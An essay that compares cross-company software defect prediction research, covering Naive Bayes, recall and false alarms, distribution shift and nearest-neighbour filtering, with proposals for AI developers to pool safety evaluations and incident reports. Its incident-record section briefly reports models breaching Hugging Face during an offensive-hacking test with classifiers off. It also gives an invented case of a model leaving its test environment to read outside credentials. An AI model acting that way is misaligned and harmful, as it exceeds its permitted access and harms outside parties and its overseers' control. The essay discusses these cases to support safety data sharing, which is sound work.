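# Cross-company defect prediction as a precedent for pooling AI developers' safety data

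## Defect prediction and the case for pooling AI safety data

Software defect prediction estimates which parts of a program contain bugs, using measurements of the program's code and history. A testing team short on time can then start with the most suspect parts. Most studies train a statistical model on past bugs from the same company. But many companies have no usable record of past bugs, so since the 2000s researchers have tested whether other companies' records can be used instead. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (Herbold, 2017) found about 50 studies from before 2016 on this and closely related questions.

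Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar choice. Each has test results and accident records that might help the others, but also commercial reasons to keep them private. Under several recent proposals, developers would pool this data while protecting proprietary information. Defect prediction researchers have already measured how much an organisation gains from using other organisations' software data, and how much of that gain remains when those organisations disguise the data before sharing it.

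### What a defect predictor does

Defect prediction studies make a prediction for each module, which is a function, a class or a file, depending on the study. Software tools compute a row of numbers for each module, covering its size, such as lines of code, and its complexity, such as the number of branches or independent paths through the code. Giger's University of Zurich lecture *Bug Prediction* adds measures of change history: how often programmers have revised a file, how many lines they altered, and how many bugs it had before. The assumption is that code that changes often, or has failed often, will fail again.

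Each past module also needs a label, defective or defect-free, which comes from bug records. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial case study, notes that most organisations already have these records in their issue-tracking systems. Turning them into labels takes work, because somebody has to connect each reported bug to the module that caused it.

A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the numbers. In Herbold's notation, *p* measurements of a module *s* give a list of numbers (*m*₁(*s*), …, *m*ₚ(*s*)), and the algorithm produces a function *h* that maps each list to 1 (defective) or 0 (defect-free). In the cross-project case, the algorithm has numbers and labels for other products, but only numbers for the product of interest.

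The algorithm that Turhan, Menzies and colleagues chose for *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, called Naive Bayes, is simple enough to follow by hand. It applies Bayes' theorem to the measurements *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on:

P(defective | *E*) = P(defective) × P(*E*₁ | defective) × P(*E*₂ | defective) × … ÷ P(*E*)

Suppose that 25 of a company's last 100 modules were defective, so the starting odds of a defect are 1 to 3. A new module's length is twice as common among defective modules as among clean ones, and its branch count is two and a half times as common. The odds that it is defective become 1/3 × 2 × 2.5, or 5 to 3. That is a probability of about 63%, so the predictor flags the module. Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it treats length and branch count as independent evidence, although longer functions tend to have more branches.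 In practice this seems to do little harm, and the method has performed about as well as more elaborate ones on the same data.

In earlier work on data from NASA projects, the two or three measurements that best predicted defects in one project were often not the best for the next, so Turhan and colleagues gave the algorithm every available measurement. This variation suggests that a predictor built at one company may not work well at another.

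### Recall, false alarm rate and precision

Three ratios describe how well a predictor performs. The table below shows an invented product with 1,000 modules, of which 100 are defective. The predictor matches the average performance that Menzies, Greenwald and Frank reported in 2007 for models trained and tested on the same project. Giger reproduces part of their paper.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
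|---|---|---|---|
| Defective modules | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Defect-free modules | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 296 | 704 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly defective modules that the predictor flags: 71 of 100, or 71%. The false alarm rate is the share of defect-free modules that it flags: 225 of 900, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged modules that are truly defective: 71 of 296, or 24%. (Many of the papers abbreviate recall as *pd* and the false alarm rate as *pf*.)

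At 24% precision, a team that inspects the 296 flagged modules finds 71 defective ones, compared with about 30 if it picked 296 modules at random. About three of every four flagged modules are still clean, so whether the inspections are worthwhile depends on the cost of an inspection and the cost of a missed bug.

Precision also depends on how common defects are, even when the predictor does not change. If 300 of the 1,000 modules were defective, the same recall and false alarm rate would give 213 correct flags and 175 false ones, and precision would rise to 55%. Turhan and colleagues left precision out of their results because only about 13% of the modules in a typical project in their data were defective, and they considered precision a poor indicator when defects are so rare. Omitting it is defensible for comparing algorithms, but a manager deciding whether to pay for inspections still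 needs to know the precision.

### Why companies want outside data and why donors hesitate

A company starting its first product has no past bugs to learn from, a small company may never collect enough, and a larger one may not have kept track. Turhan and colleagues encountered this problem in 2007, when a Turkish software firm in a very competitive market wanted a defect predictor but had no bug history. The researchers trained one on NASA data and ran it on the firm's code. The firm checked the flagged code, found bugs, and asked for more studies. This was one informal trial with no comparison group, and systematic tests have since shown that predictors trained on one organization's data often perform badly on another's code without adjustment. Still, the trial shows the appeal of borrowing data, because the firm got a usable predictor without waiting to collect its own bug data.

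Sharing defect data is less attractive to the donor. A table of module measurements shows how large a product is, where its complicated parts lie and how much of it was faulty, even though it contains no source code. In the public NASA data, for instance, about 7% of modules were defective in one satellite's flight software and 32% in a video guidance system. A competitor or a customer could use figures like these. NASA's verification contractors had to bid against one another for contracts every three years, and they were reluctant to release data that might hurt their bids. Turhan and colleagues write that the NASA data took years of negotiation to obtain, and that even then they could not see project or module names.

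Sharing the trained model instead of the data does not fully remove the problem. Malik, Adams and Hassan report in *Towards Graph-Anonymization of Software Analytics Data* that organisations also withhold models, because an outsider might reconstruct the training data from them. Individuals are at risk too, since records of which engineer introduced which bug can be used to judge staff. *Learning from Past Mistakes* warns that without explicit safeguards such analysis could damage trust even inside the company that collected the data.

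### The proposals to pool AI safety data

Much of this has a parallel among AI developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation that include joint safety testing, exchange of evaluation metrics, and disclosure of incidents and near misses between companies. Felstead's main concern is US antitrust law, an obstacle that rarely comes up in the defect literature. Competitors who exchange sensitive information may attract attention under that law, and the possibility alone can deter them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for anonymisation, aggregation and access controls that would let companies share incident details without exposing proprietary information about their models. A coalition that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike has drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme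 for confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses.

These proposals draw on precedents from fields other than defect prediction. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which aviation staff report voluntarily and in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry body through which the leading developers already exchange some safety information, draws on aviation and nuclear energy. No published work appears to compare the proposals with cross-company defect prediction, so nobody in either field has yet had the chance to criticise the comparison made here.

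The data that developers might pool fall into two kinds, which differ enough that an argument about one may fail for the other.

### What an evaluation result contains

An evaluation result is the score or finding from a test of an AI model's capabilities or behaviour, together with the conditions of the test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, designed a common format for such results, and its fields are a reasonable guide to what a pool would hold. A record in roughly that format might look like this (the entries are invented):

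| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer of the model |
| Model and access | Unreleased model, on the developer's own servers, safety filters off |
| Test | 60 private tasks in breaking into computer systems |
| Settings | One attempt per task, command-line access, two-hour limit |
| Score | 21 of 60 tasks solved (35%, standard error 6 points) |
| Direction | Higher means more dangerous capability |
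| Transcripts of each attempt | Withheld |

The conditions of a test are as important as the score. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, a language model that different evaluators scored at 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam because they ran the test with different software. Public results often omit such details. Across the 31 reporting formats in the collection, an average of 23% of records give the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% name the platform that ran the model. These figures mostly describe public benchmarks. Records in a confidential pool might be more complete, but they might also be less complete, because developers could regard some of the missing fields as proprietary.

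### What an incident record contains

An incident record is a structured account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a security breach by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had caused the breach when they acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test of offensive hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena write in a commentary on the case that the researchers had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block such high-risk activity.

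Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, propose a reporting template for AI incidents in general. An invented event of the same type would fill it in somewhat as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report type | Initial |
| Start and detection | 3 March (estimated); 5 March (known) |
| What the system did | Left its test environment and read login credentials on an outside company's server |
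| System | Unreleased language model, internal version |
| Configuration | Acted without human approval of each step; command-line access; safety filters off |
| Who was affected | One outside company; number of users unknown |
| Suspected factors | Faulty network isolation; test instructions that set no limits on targets |

Such a form contains far less than the evidence behind it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft SAFE rules would have members preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to other software and its permissions. Public databases have little of this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), note that existing databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions and lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools.

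If a firewall had stopped the agent in the example, the event would be a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events, while the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Two companies that follow different definitions could contribute quite different records even if the same events happened at both.

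### Three uses of a pool

A recipient of pooled records might use them to train a predictor. It could try to estimate, for example, whether a planned deployment will lead to unauthorised access, given the agent's permissions, tools and safeguards, or how a new model will score on a test that is expensive to run. Defect prediction researchers test this use directly by training on the donors' modules, predicting which of the recipient's modules are defective, and comparing the predictions with the bugs that the recipient actually had. However, the NASA data list every module, clean or defective, so an algorithm can learn what separates the two, whereas a pool of incident records lists only the deployments in which something went wrong. Evaluation results are closer to the defect data in this respect, because a test produces a score whether or not the model does anything alarming.

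A pool could also help to estimate how often incidents occur. Insurers need such figures to set prices, and a developer might want to know how many agents in a million sessions exceed their permissions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance industry, describes current data as deep but siloed, because each company has detailed logs of its own systems' failures but sees little of other companies' data.

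Defect research is relevant to this use, though it wasn't designed for it, because the share of defective modules is a frequency that varies a great deal between projects. If managers of the NASA video guidance system mentioned above had estimated their defect rate from the pooled data of the six other NASA projects in the study, they would have expected about 11% of their modules to be defective. The true figure was 32%. More data from the same six projects would have made the estimate more precise without correcting it. Incident pools have a further problem, since a count of incidents can be turned into a rate only if someone also reports the number of sessions or deployments.

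The remaining use is to pass on warnings and lessons. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can tell the others, and they can check their own systems the same day. This seems to be much of the aim behind the SAFE proposal's plan to identify recurring failures of security controls and publish guidance on them. Sharing warnings requires no statistical model, and a single well-described case can be enough. The defect literature contains little evidence on this use, because the studies score predictors on whether they flag the right modules, and a row of code measurements doesn't teach a programmer anything that applies elsewhere. The NASA files recorded the size and complexity of each faulty module, but not its name or what the programmer had got wrong.

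## How predictors trained on other companies' data perform without adjustment

Two experiments published in 2009 tested borrowed data more systematically than the Turkish firm's informal trial. In both, researchers trained a predictor on some projects and ran it on another project's code, without adjusting the data to fit the new project. The predictors mostly performed poorly, for reasons that also matter to anyone planning to pool other kinds of data.

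### 622 pairs of projects

*Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) used data on 12 large systems. Eight were Microsoft products or components, including Internet Explorer and the database SQL Server. The others were the Firefox browser, the programming tool Eclipse, and two products of the Apache Software Foundation. Counting different versions and levels of detail separately, the researchers had 28 data sets. They formed 622 pairs of these, training a predictor on one data set and testing it on the other. The inputs were mostly measures of change, such as the share of a module's lines that programmers had added, deleted or modified, but they also included the module's complexity and the bugs known before release.

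A pair counted as a success if precision, recall and accuracy were all above 0.75. Accuracy is the share of all modules that the predictor labels correctly. Only 21 of the 622 pairs (3.4%) succeeded.

This is a strict test. In a talk also titled *Cross-project defect prediction*, Zimmermann listed six predictors from an earlier study that were trained and tested on the same project, and only two of them exceeded 0.75 on both precision and recall. So many of the 601 failures may still have been of some use to a testing team. Even so, two out of six is a much higher success rate than 21 out of 622. The experiment also paired projects rather than companies, and eight of the 12 systems came from Microsoft, so many of the pairs were within one company. The 3.4% therefore can't be read as the success rate for data from a different company.

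The pairing of Firefox with Internet Explorer gave the strangest result:

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Internet Explorer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Internet Explorer | Firefox | 0.54 | 0.04 |

A predictor trained on Firefox found 88% of the defective modules in Internet Explorer, and about three-quarters of the modules it flagged were defective. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer found only 4% of Firefox's defective modules, too few to be useful in practice, even though both products are web browsers written largely in C and C++. Hosseini, Turhan and Gunarathna (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-analysis on Cross Project Defect Prediction*, note that across the whole experiment, predictors trained on open-source projects worked better on closed-source projects than the reverse. A pool could therefore serve one member well and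 another badly, even if both contribute records of the same quality.

### Whether similar projects make better donors

An obvious response is to borrow data only from similar organisations. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two projects in each pair on dozens of characteristics and ran 375 statistical tests to see which characteristics went with better or worse predictions. They tightened the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. Some of the results are below, with a dash where there was no significant effect.

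| Donor and recipient | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of product | — | — | Higher |
| Both from Microsoft | Higher | — | Lower |
| Both from Apache | — | Lower | — |
| Same programming language | — | Lower | Higher |
| Both open source | — | Lower | Higher |
| Both use code reviews | Higher | Higher | Lower |

When two projects shared a domain, meaning the same kind of product, accuracy was higher but precision and recall were not significantly different. Accuracy is the least informative of the three measures when defects are rare. If 13% of modules are defective, a predictor that flags nothing is 87% accurate. Sharing a company had mixed effects, which differed between Microsoft and Apache. The results for shared process were the most encouraging. Precision and recall were both higher when both projects used code reviews, but recall was lower when both were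 open source than for other combinations. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that choosing a donor from the same domain, or with the same process, does not lead to accurate predictions.

Recall and accuracy often moved in opposite directions in these tests, as one would expect if a characteristic mainly affected how many modules the predictor flagged rather than how well it distinguished defective modules from clean ones. The 622 pairs also reuse the same 12 systems, so "both from Apache" describes just two products. Correcting for the number of tests does not remove this weakness.

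The researchers did find combinations of characteristics that worked better, using decision trees, which sort pairs of projects by a sequence of questions. Recall was highest, at 0.73, in the group where the two projects were not both developed across several countries, they were not both aimed at programmers, and the recipient had relatively more pre-release bugs than the donor. The last condition is hard to check, since a company that needs outside data often has no bug counts to compare. Zimmermann listed replication on more projects as future work.

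These findings count against the simplest way for AI developers to organise a pool, which is to match companies that build similar products. Two developers of coding agents might each have data that is useful to the other, but the browser results show that somebody would have to test this in both directions.

### NASA projects and household appliances

The second experiment compared outside data directly with a company's own. Turhan and colleagues treated seven NASA projects, developed by different teams at different sites, as seven companies. For each project, they set aside a random 10% of the modules as a test. They trained one Naive Bayes predictor on the remaining 90% and another on all the data from the other six projects, then ran both on the test modules. They repeated this 20 times, putting the data in a new random order each time.

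They then repeated the comparison on software for a washing machine, a dishwasher and a refrigerator, all from one Turkish company. Here the outside data came from the seven NASA projects, and the company's own data came from its other two appliances. The median results were:

| Recipient | Training data | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA projects | Own | 75% | 29% |
| NASA projects | Outside | 97% | 64% |
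| Turkish appliances | Own | 88% | 29% |
| Turkish appliances | Outside | 95% | 65% |

Training on other companies' data raised recall, and Turhan and colleagues knew of no higher recall on the NASA data. But it also more than doubled the false alarm rate in both settings. Predictors trained on spacecraft data showed nearly the same pattern on kitchen appliance software as on other NASA projects.

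Individual results vary widely around the medians. For one satellite's flight software, the predictor trained on outside data found every defective module in the median test, but it also flagged 93% of the clean ones. For one of the three systems that manage the storage of ground data, outside data made no significant difference to either rate. That system was written in Java and most of the donor projects in C++, so the outside data's performance evidently did not depend on a shared language. Among the appliances, one product accounts for the whole gain in recall, from 40% to 95%. In the other two, outside data added false alarms and found no more defects. These products are small, and two of them have only eight defective modules each, so the individual figures are rough.

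Turhan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the variety in a large pool. Data from more projects include more kinds of error, so the predictor detects more defects, but they also include more material that is irrelevant to the recipient. Measurements of a complicated search algorithm, for example, are little help in predicting whether a simple function that adds numbers will fail.

This explanation seems incomplete, because a predictor can raise its recall by flagging more modules. If it flagged 64% of modules at random, its recall and false alarm rate would both be about 64%. The gap between the two rates is therefore a rough guide to how well the predictor separates defective modules from clean ones. On the NASA projects, the gap was 46 percentage points with their own data and 33 with outside data. For the appliances, it fell from 59 points to 30. These differences between medians are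 only approximate, but they suggest that predictors trained on outside data flagged far more modules and were also worse at telling defective modules from clean ones.

Hosseini and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their review of 30 studies, where predictors trained on other projects tended to gain recall but lose precision. It is difficult to compare studies more exactly. Herbold had hoped to identify the best methods in the literature but gave up on ranking them because the studies used such different data, algorithms and measures.

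### Who can accept the false alarms

Apply the NASA medians to the earlier invented product, with 100 defective modules among 1,000:

| Training data | Defective modules found | Clean modules flagged | Total inspections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 75 | 261 | 336 | 22% |
| Outside | 97 | 576 | 673 | 14% |

The predictor trained on outside data finds 22 more defective modules but requires 337 more inspections, or about 15 for each additional defective module. If an inspection takes two hours, finding each one takes about 30 hours of work. That is worthwhile for a team writing flight software, because a missed defect could mean losing a spacecraft. An ordinary software firm would lose money on it, because it can often correct a bug after release in a few hours. The firm would also have to inspect two-thirds of its code, even though it wanted a predictor because it lacked the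 time to inspect everything.

Turhan and colleagues say frequent false alarms are also tolerable when checking an alarm takes almost no effort, or when the predictor flags only a small fraction of the data. They showed their results to five groups of users in the United States and Turkey, and none could accept a false alarm rate of 64%.

Even a safety-critical buyer gains less than a recall of 97% suggests. A team that must find every bug can inspect every module. Compared with that, the predictor in the example saves 327 inspections but misses three defective modules, and some teams would refuse that trade. For the satellite software, the predictor flagged 93% of clean modules, so it would have saved almost no work. Unadjusted outside data seem to suit a fairly narrow group of buyers who will pay a great deal to find another bug but can't afford to check every module.

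AI developers could probably accept frequent false alarms in some cases but not in others. An unnecessary retest does far less harm than releasing a model that can help someone build a weapon. But if a predictor raised an alarm about two-thirds of routine deployments, staff would soon stop reading the alarms.

### A related question in cost estimation

Software researchers had already studied whether other companies' data can predict how much work a project will take. The comparison is useful because companies are just as short of local data for these predictions, and the models predict an amount of effort rather than a yes or no. In *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies*, Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos (2007) reviewed ten papers that compared models built on other companies' data with models built on a company's own. Seven of the papers had independent results. The models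 built on other companies' data were as good in three of those and significantly worse in the other four.

Kitchenham and colleagues called this inconclusive, and wrote that outside data would help some organisations but serve others poorly. They could not combine the results statistically because the studies followed different procedures. They noticed that a company's own data performed better in every study that had fewer than 20 local projects and tested the model by leaving out one project at a time.

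*Cross- vs. within-company cost estimation studies revisited* (Ferrucci et al., 2014) extended the review with 11 more papers, eight of which had usable independent results. Two found no significant difference between outside data and a company's own, and two found a difference in some trials but not in others. The remaining four found a significant difference, and in one of these the outside data were better. Across both reviews, about half of the evidence indicated that outside data were not significantly worse. This is weaker than a finding that the two are equally good, because a study may be too small to detect a difference.

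The second review also undermines any rule about company size. In the newer papers, studies with larger local data sets were more likely to find a significant difference. A company could not have told from either review whether it would benefit.

Results with outside data look better in cost estimation than in defect prediction. Outside data did about as well as local data in a substantial share of cost studies, while 3.4% of pairs in the Zimmermann experiment counted as successes. Much of this difference comes from how success was defined. The cost studies compared outside data with local data, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether the predictions were good in absolute terms. In both fields, results varied greatly with the recipient.

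### Three kinds of distribution shift

A predictor works on new data to the extent that the new data resemble the data it was trained on. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift. *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (Avelino, Junior and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a major challenge, 17 years after the two experiments above.

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) formally define dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(*y*, *x*) between the training data and the data on which the predictor is used. Here *x* is a module's measurements, *y* is its label, defective or clean, and P(*y*, *x*) is how often each combination of the two occurs. They distinguish three main kinds of shift.

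In *covariate shift*, the recipient's modules have a different distribution of measurements, P(*x*), but a module with given measurements is equally likely to be defective at either company, so P(*y* | *x*) is the same. Suppose that at both companies 5% of short modules and 25% of long ones are defective, and that the predictor flags every long module.

| | Short modules | Long modules | Recall | False alarm rate |
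|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 800 | 200 | 50 of 90 (56%) | 150 of 910 (16%) |
| Recipient | 200 | 800 | 200 of 210 (95%) | 600 of 790 (76%) |

The rule holds as well at the recipient as at the donor, but most of the recipient's modules are long, so recall and false alarms both rise steeply. Turhan and colleagues found a similar pattern.

Covariate shift may also explain much of the difference between the two browsers that Zimmermann left unexplained. According to figures in the talk, the lines that programmers changed in Internet Explorer amounted to about 96% of its total size, compared with between 20% and 30% in Firefox. A predictor trained on Internet Explorer would have associated defects with very heavy change, and few Firefox modules would have reached that level. A predictor trained on Firefox would have used a lower threshold, which most Internet Explorer modules would have exceeded.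 The results across all the pairs fit this account, since recall tended to be higher and accuracy lower when the recipient's typical module had a larger share of added lines than the donor's.

Differences of this size are common. *Cross–Project Defect Prediction With Respect To Code Ownership Model* (Jureczko and Madeyski, 2015) compared insurance software from one vendor with open-source and student projects. Classes in the insurance software depended on about 12 other classes on average, compared with about five in the open-source and student code. A predictor that treated ten dependencies as a warning sign would flag a typical insurance class but not a typical open-source one.

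In *prior probability shift*, the defect rate P(*y*) differs between companies but P(*x* | *y*) is the same. Defective modules look alike at both companies, and so do clean ones, but a larger share of modules is defective at one company. In the earlier Naive Bayes example, the evidence multiplied starting odds of 1 to 3 by five, which gave a probability of 63%. If the same module belongs to a company where only 7% of modules are defective, the starting odds are 7 to 93, the same evidence raises them to 35 to 93, and the probability is 27%. A predictor that keeps the donor's starting odds will still calculate 63% and wrongly flag the module.

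The opposite error is also possible. In the NASA video guidance system, which has a 32% defect rate, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 70% that the module is defective. A predictor that started from the 11% rate of the other six projects would estimate 38% and classify the module as clean.

A difference in defect rates is the easiest shift to correct, because a company that knows its own rate can put it into the formula in place of the donor's. A company without bug records could estimate its rate by inspecting a random sample of modules. A recorded rate may also differ from the true one. Jureczko and Madeyski counted 0.74 defects per class in the open-source projects and 0.23 in the insurance software, and part of that gap may reflect how many people were looking for bugs and reporting them.

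In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and defects, P(*y* | *x*), differs between companies, so the same measurements imply a different risk. Suppose that two companies each have 200 complicated modules and 800 simple ones, and that 140 modules are defective at each. At the donor, 30% of the complicated modules and 10% of the simple ones are defective. At the recipient, the most experienced programmers write all the complicated code, so 10% of the complicated modules and 15% of the simple ones are defective. A predictor that flags complicated modules has a precision of 30% at the donor but only 10% at the recipient. That is worse than picking the recipient's modules at random, which would give a precision of about 14%.

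Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three. There is some evidence of it in real code. In the student projects, classes at the bottom of a deep inheritance hierarchy (which take much of their behaviour from other classes) tended to have more defects, with a correlation of 0.29. In the insurance software the correlation was −0.07, which is close to zero, so the safer reading is that a useful warning sign in the student projects was nearly useless there. Jureczko and Madeyski also cite an earlier study of a single project written in two languages, in which defects increased with the number of connections between classes in the C++ code but decreased in the Java code. Class length was more dependable. Longer classes had more defects in all three groups, although the correlation was about twice as strong in the student projects as in the other two.

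Real donors and recipients usually differ in several of these ways at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they considered the problem impossible to solve when the relation changes together with the inputs or the outcome rate. Sometimes we can still tell which shift matters most. In the satellite flight software, 7% of modules were defective, compared with about 14% in the six donor projects. Training on the donors therefore roughly doubles the starting odds, which is probably not enough to raise a false alarm rate from 27% to 93%. Different inputs are a more likely cause, and Turhan and colleagues found that false alarms fell sharply when they kept only the donor modules most similar to the recipient's.

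Inputs are also the only one of the three that a company without bug records can check in advance. It can measure every module it has written with software tools and compare the results with the donor's. It cannot know its defect rate, or how its measurements relate to defects, until it has found some bugs.

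## How filtering for locally similar data works

Turhan and colleagues used this comparison of measurements for local filtering, which keeps the donor modules most similar to the recipient's and discards the rest before training. Most later methods for adjusting outside data are variations on local filtering or alternatives to it.

### The nearest-neighbour filter

The filter has five steps:

1. Measure the local modules whose defects the recipient wants to predict. They need no labels.
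2. Calculate the distance from each local module to every donor module.
3. For each local module, pick the ten closest donor modules.
4. Merge all the picks into one set and drop duplicates, since one donor module can be close to several local ones.
5. Train the predictor on this set, using the donors' labels.

The distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, extended to as many dimensions as there are measurements:

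d(*s*, *t*) = √[(*x*₁(*s*) − *x*₁(*t*))² + … + (*x*ₚ(*s*) − *x*ₚ(*t*))²]

Here *s* is a local module, *t* is a donor module, and *x*ᵢ is the natural logarithm of measurement *i*. The logarithms make the distance depend on ratios, so the difference between 20 and 40 lines counts the same as the difference between 200 and 400. With raw numbers, a few enormous modules and the measurements with the largest values would dominate.

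Each local module adds at most ten donor modules to the training set, so a recipient with 100 modules trains on at most 1,000, however large the pool is. Extra donors can still improve the matches. Turhan and colleagues did not tune the number ten and left possible improvements to later work.

The filter's test of similarity is crude. It gives every measurement equal weight and ignores what the code is for. The 19 measurements that the NASA projects share include several counts of lines and symbols that tend to rise and fall together, so the code it selects is probably similar mainly in size.

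### A worked example

Suppose a recipient has two modules. Module 1 has 200 lines and 20 branches, and module 2 has 400 lines and 50 branches. A pool holds six donor modules, and the filter picks two neighbours for each local module instead of ten.

| Donor module | Lines | Branches | Label | Distance to module 1 | Distance to module 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Clean | 4.24 | 5.38 |
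| B | 20 | 2 | Clean | 3.26 | 4.40 |
| C | 40 | 5 | Defective | 2.12 | 3.26 |
| D | 180 | 20 | Clean | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| E | 300 | 30 | Clean | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| F | 500 | 60 | Defective | 1.43 | 0.29 |

The distance from module 1 to E, for instance, is √[(ln 300 − ln 200)² + (ln 30 − ln 20)²] = √(0.405² + 0.405²) = 0.57. D and E are nearest to module 1, and F and E are nearest to module 2. Merging the two pairs and dropping the second copy of E leaves D, E and F.

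A simple predictor that uses only module length shows how the filter can change predictions. It averages the logarithms of length separately for the defective and clean donor modules, then flags any local module whose log length is closer to the defective average. With all six donor modules, the cutoff is about 90 lines, so the predictor flags both local modules. With only D, E and F, the cutoff rises to about 341 lines, and it flags only module 2. If module 1 is clean, the filter has removed a false alarm.

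The tiny modules A, B and C made the predictor worse here, even though their labels were correct. A predictor that had learned the right risk for modules of every size could have used them safely, but simple predictors can't learn this. Naive Bayes, as Turhan and colleagues used it, summarises each measurement with one bell curve for defective modules and another for clean ones, and large numbers of irrelevant modules distort both curves.

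### What the filter changed in the original tests

Turhan and colleagues added filtered data to their earlier comparison of outside data with a company's own. They repeated the test 100 times with new random splits, so the unfiltered figures differ slightly from those of their first experiment. These are the medians, in percent:

| Recipient | Recall: all outside | Recall: filtered | Recall: own | False alarms: all outside | False alarms: filtered | False alarms: own |
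|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft instrument | 98 | 82 | 80 | 91 | 44 | 33 |
| Combustion experiment | 90 | 68 | 50 | 68 | 33 | 26 |
| Satellite flight software | 99 | 77 | 62 | 94 | 48 | 28 |
| Ground data storage 1 | 94 | 65 | 82 | 60 | 24 | 35 |
| Ground data storage 2 | 94 | 79 | 82 | 67 | 25 | 26 |
| Ground data storage 3 (Java) | 81 | 65 | 80 | 27 | 18 | 21 |
| Video guidance system | 83 | 56 | 67 | 71 | 31 | 36 |
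| Appliance with 107 modules | 100 | 70 | 40 | 62 | 25 | 3 |
| Appliance with 63 modules | 88 | 88 | 88 | 56 | 38 | 40 |
| Appliance with 36 modules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 29 |

False alarms fell for every recipient when the filter was used. Across the NASA projects, Turhan and colleagues report an overall median false-alarm rate of 32% with the filter and 64% without it. They give no overall figure for recall with the filter, but the middle value of the seven NASA medians is 68%, compared with 94% using all the outside data and 80% using the projects' own data.

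The filter seems to have done more than make the predictor flag fewer modules, because it also widened the gap between recall and the false alarm rate on the NASA projects. Averaged over the seven projects, the gap was 23 percentage points with all outside data, 38 with filtered data and 43 with the projects' own data. By this rough measure, the filter recovered about three-quarters of the lost ability to tell defective modules from clean ones. The exception was the Java system, where unfiltered outside data had already worked well and filtering narrowed the gap from 54 points to 47.

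In the combustion experiment, 31 of the 403 modules were defective. A testing team using all the outside data would inspect about 280 modules to find 28 defective ones, or ten inspections for each. With filtered data, it would inspect 144 to find 21, or about seven for each. A team picking modules at random would need to inspect 274 to find 21.

Turhan and colleagues still recommended using a company's own data wherever it exists. In the NASA projects, filtered data never gave both higher recall and fewer false alarms than local data, because the three projects where it gave higher recall were also the three where it gave more false alarms. For the appliances, filtered data seems at least as good as the firm's own data, but the firm's data was easier to match because it came from the firm's other products and amounted to only about 90 to 150 modules.

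### How much local data is enough

The case for borrowing also depends on how long a company must wait for data of its own. Turhan and colleagues trained predictors on 100, 200, 300 and more randomly chosen modules from each NASA project and tested them on the rest. They scored each predictor by its *balance*, which combines the two error rates:

balance = 1 − √[((false alarm rate)² + (1 − recall)²) ÷ 2]

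A perfect predictor scores 1. The researchers then looked for the smallest training set that never did significantly worse than a larger one. That size was 100 modules for five projects, 200 for another, and 300 for the satellite flight software. The result for the video guidance system means little, because the project had fewer than 200 modules and they could test only one size.

Turhan and colleagues suggest that counts of lines and symbols contain limited information, all of which a small sample can capture. They estimate that building and testing 100 modules of typical length takes 2.4 to 3.7 person-months. A company with no records should therefore start with filtered outside data while it collects its own, then switch to its own data after a few months.

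This timetable may be optimistic. The 100 modules were a random sample from finished projects, and the first 100 that a company completes may be less representative. In four of the seven projects, fewer than 10% of modules were defective, so 100 modules from one of these projects would usually include fewer than ten defective ones. The same researchers also worked with a telecommunications company, where the first results came in the eighth month. The company's mature system had about 750,000 lines of code and produced around 25 recorded defects a month.

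The switch can be gradual. Herbold describes two later studies in which Turhan and colleagues added filtered outside modules to a project's own. In the smaller study, seven of ten products showed no significant change. In the larger one, balance improved significantly in about half the cases and fell significantly in none. This held even when the researchers kept only a tenth of the local data.

### Starting from the donor data, or weighting it

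The Peters filter reverses the direction of the search by starting from the donor modules. Peters, Menzies and Marcus (2012) reasoned that when local data are scarce, other projects contain more information than the local one, so the structure of the donor data should guide the selection. The filter first matches each donor module to its nearest local module. For each local module with at least one match, it then keeps the closest matched donor module.

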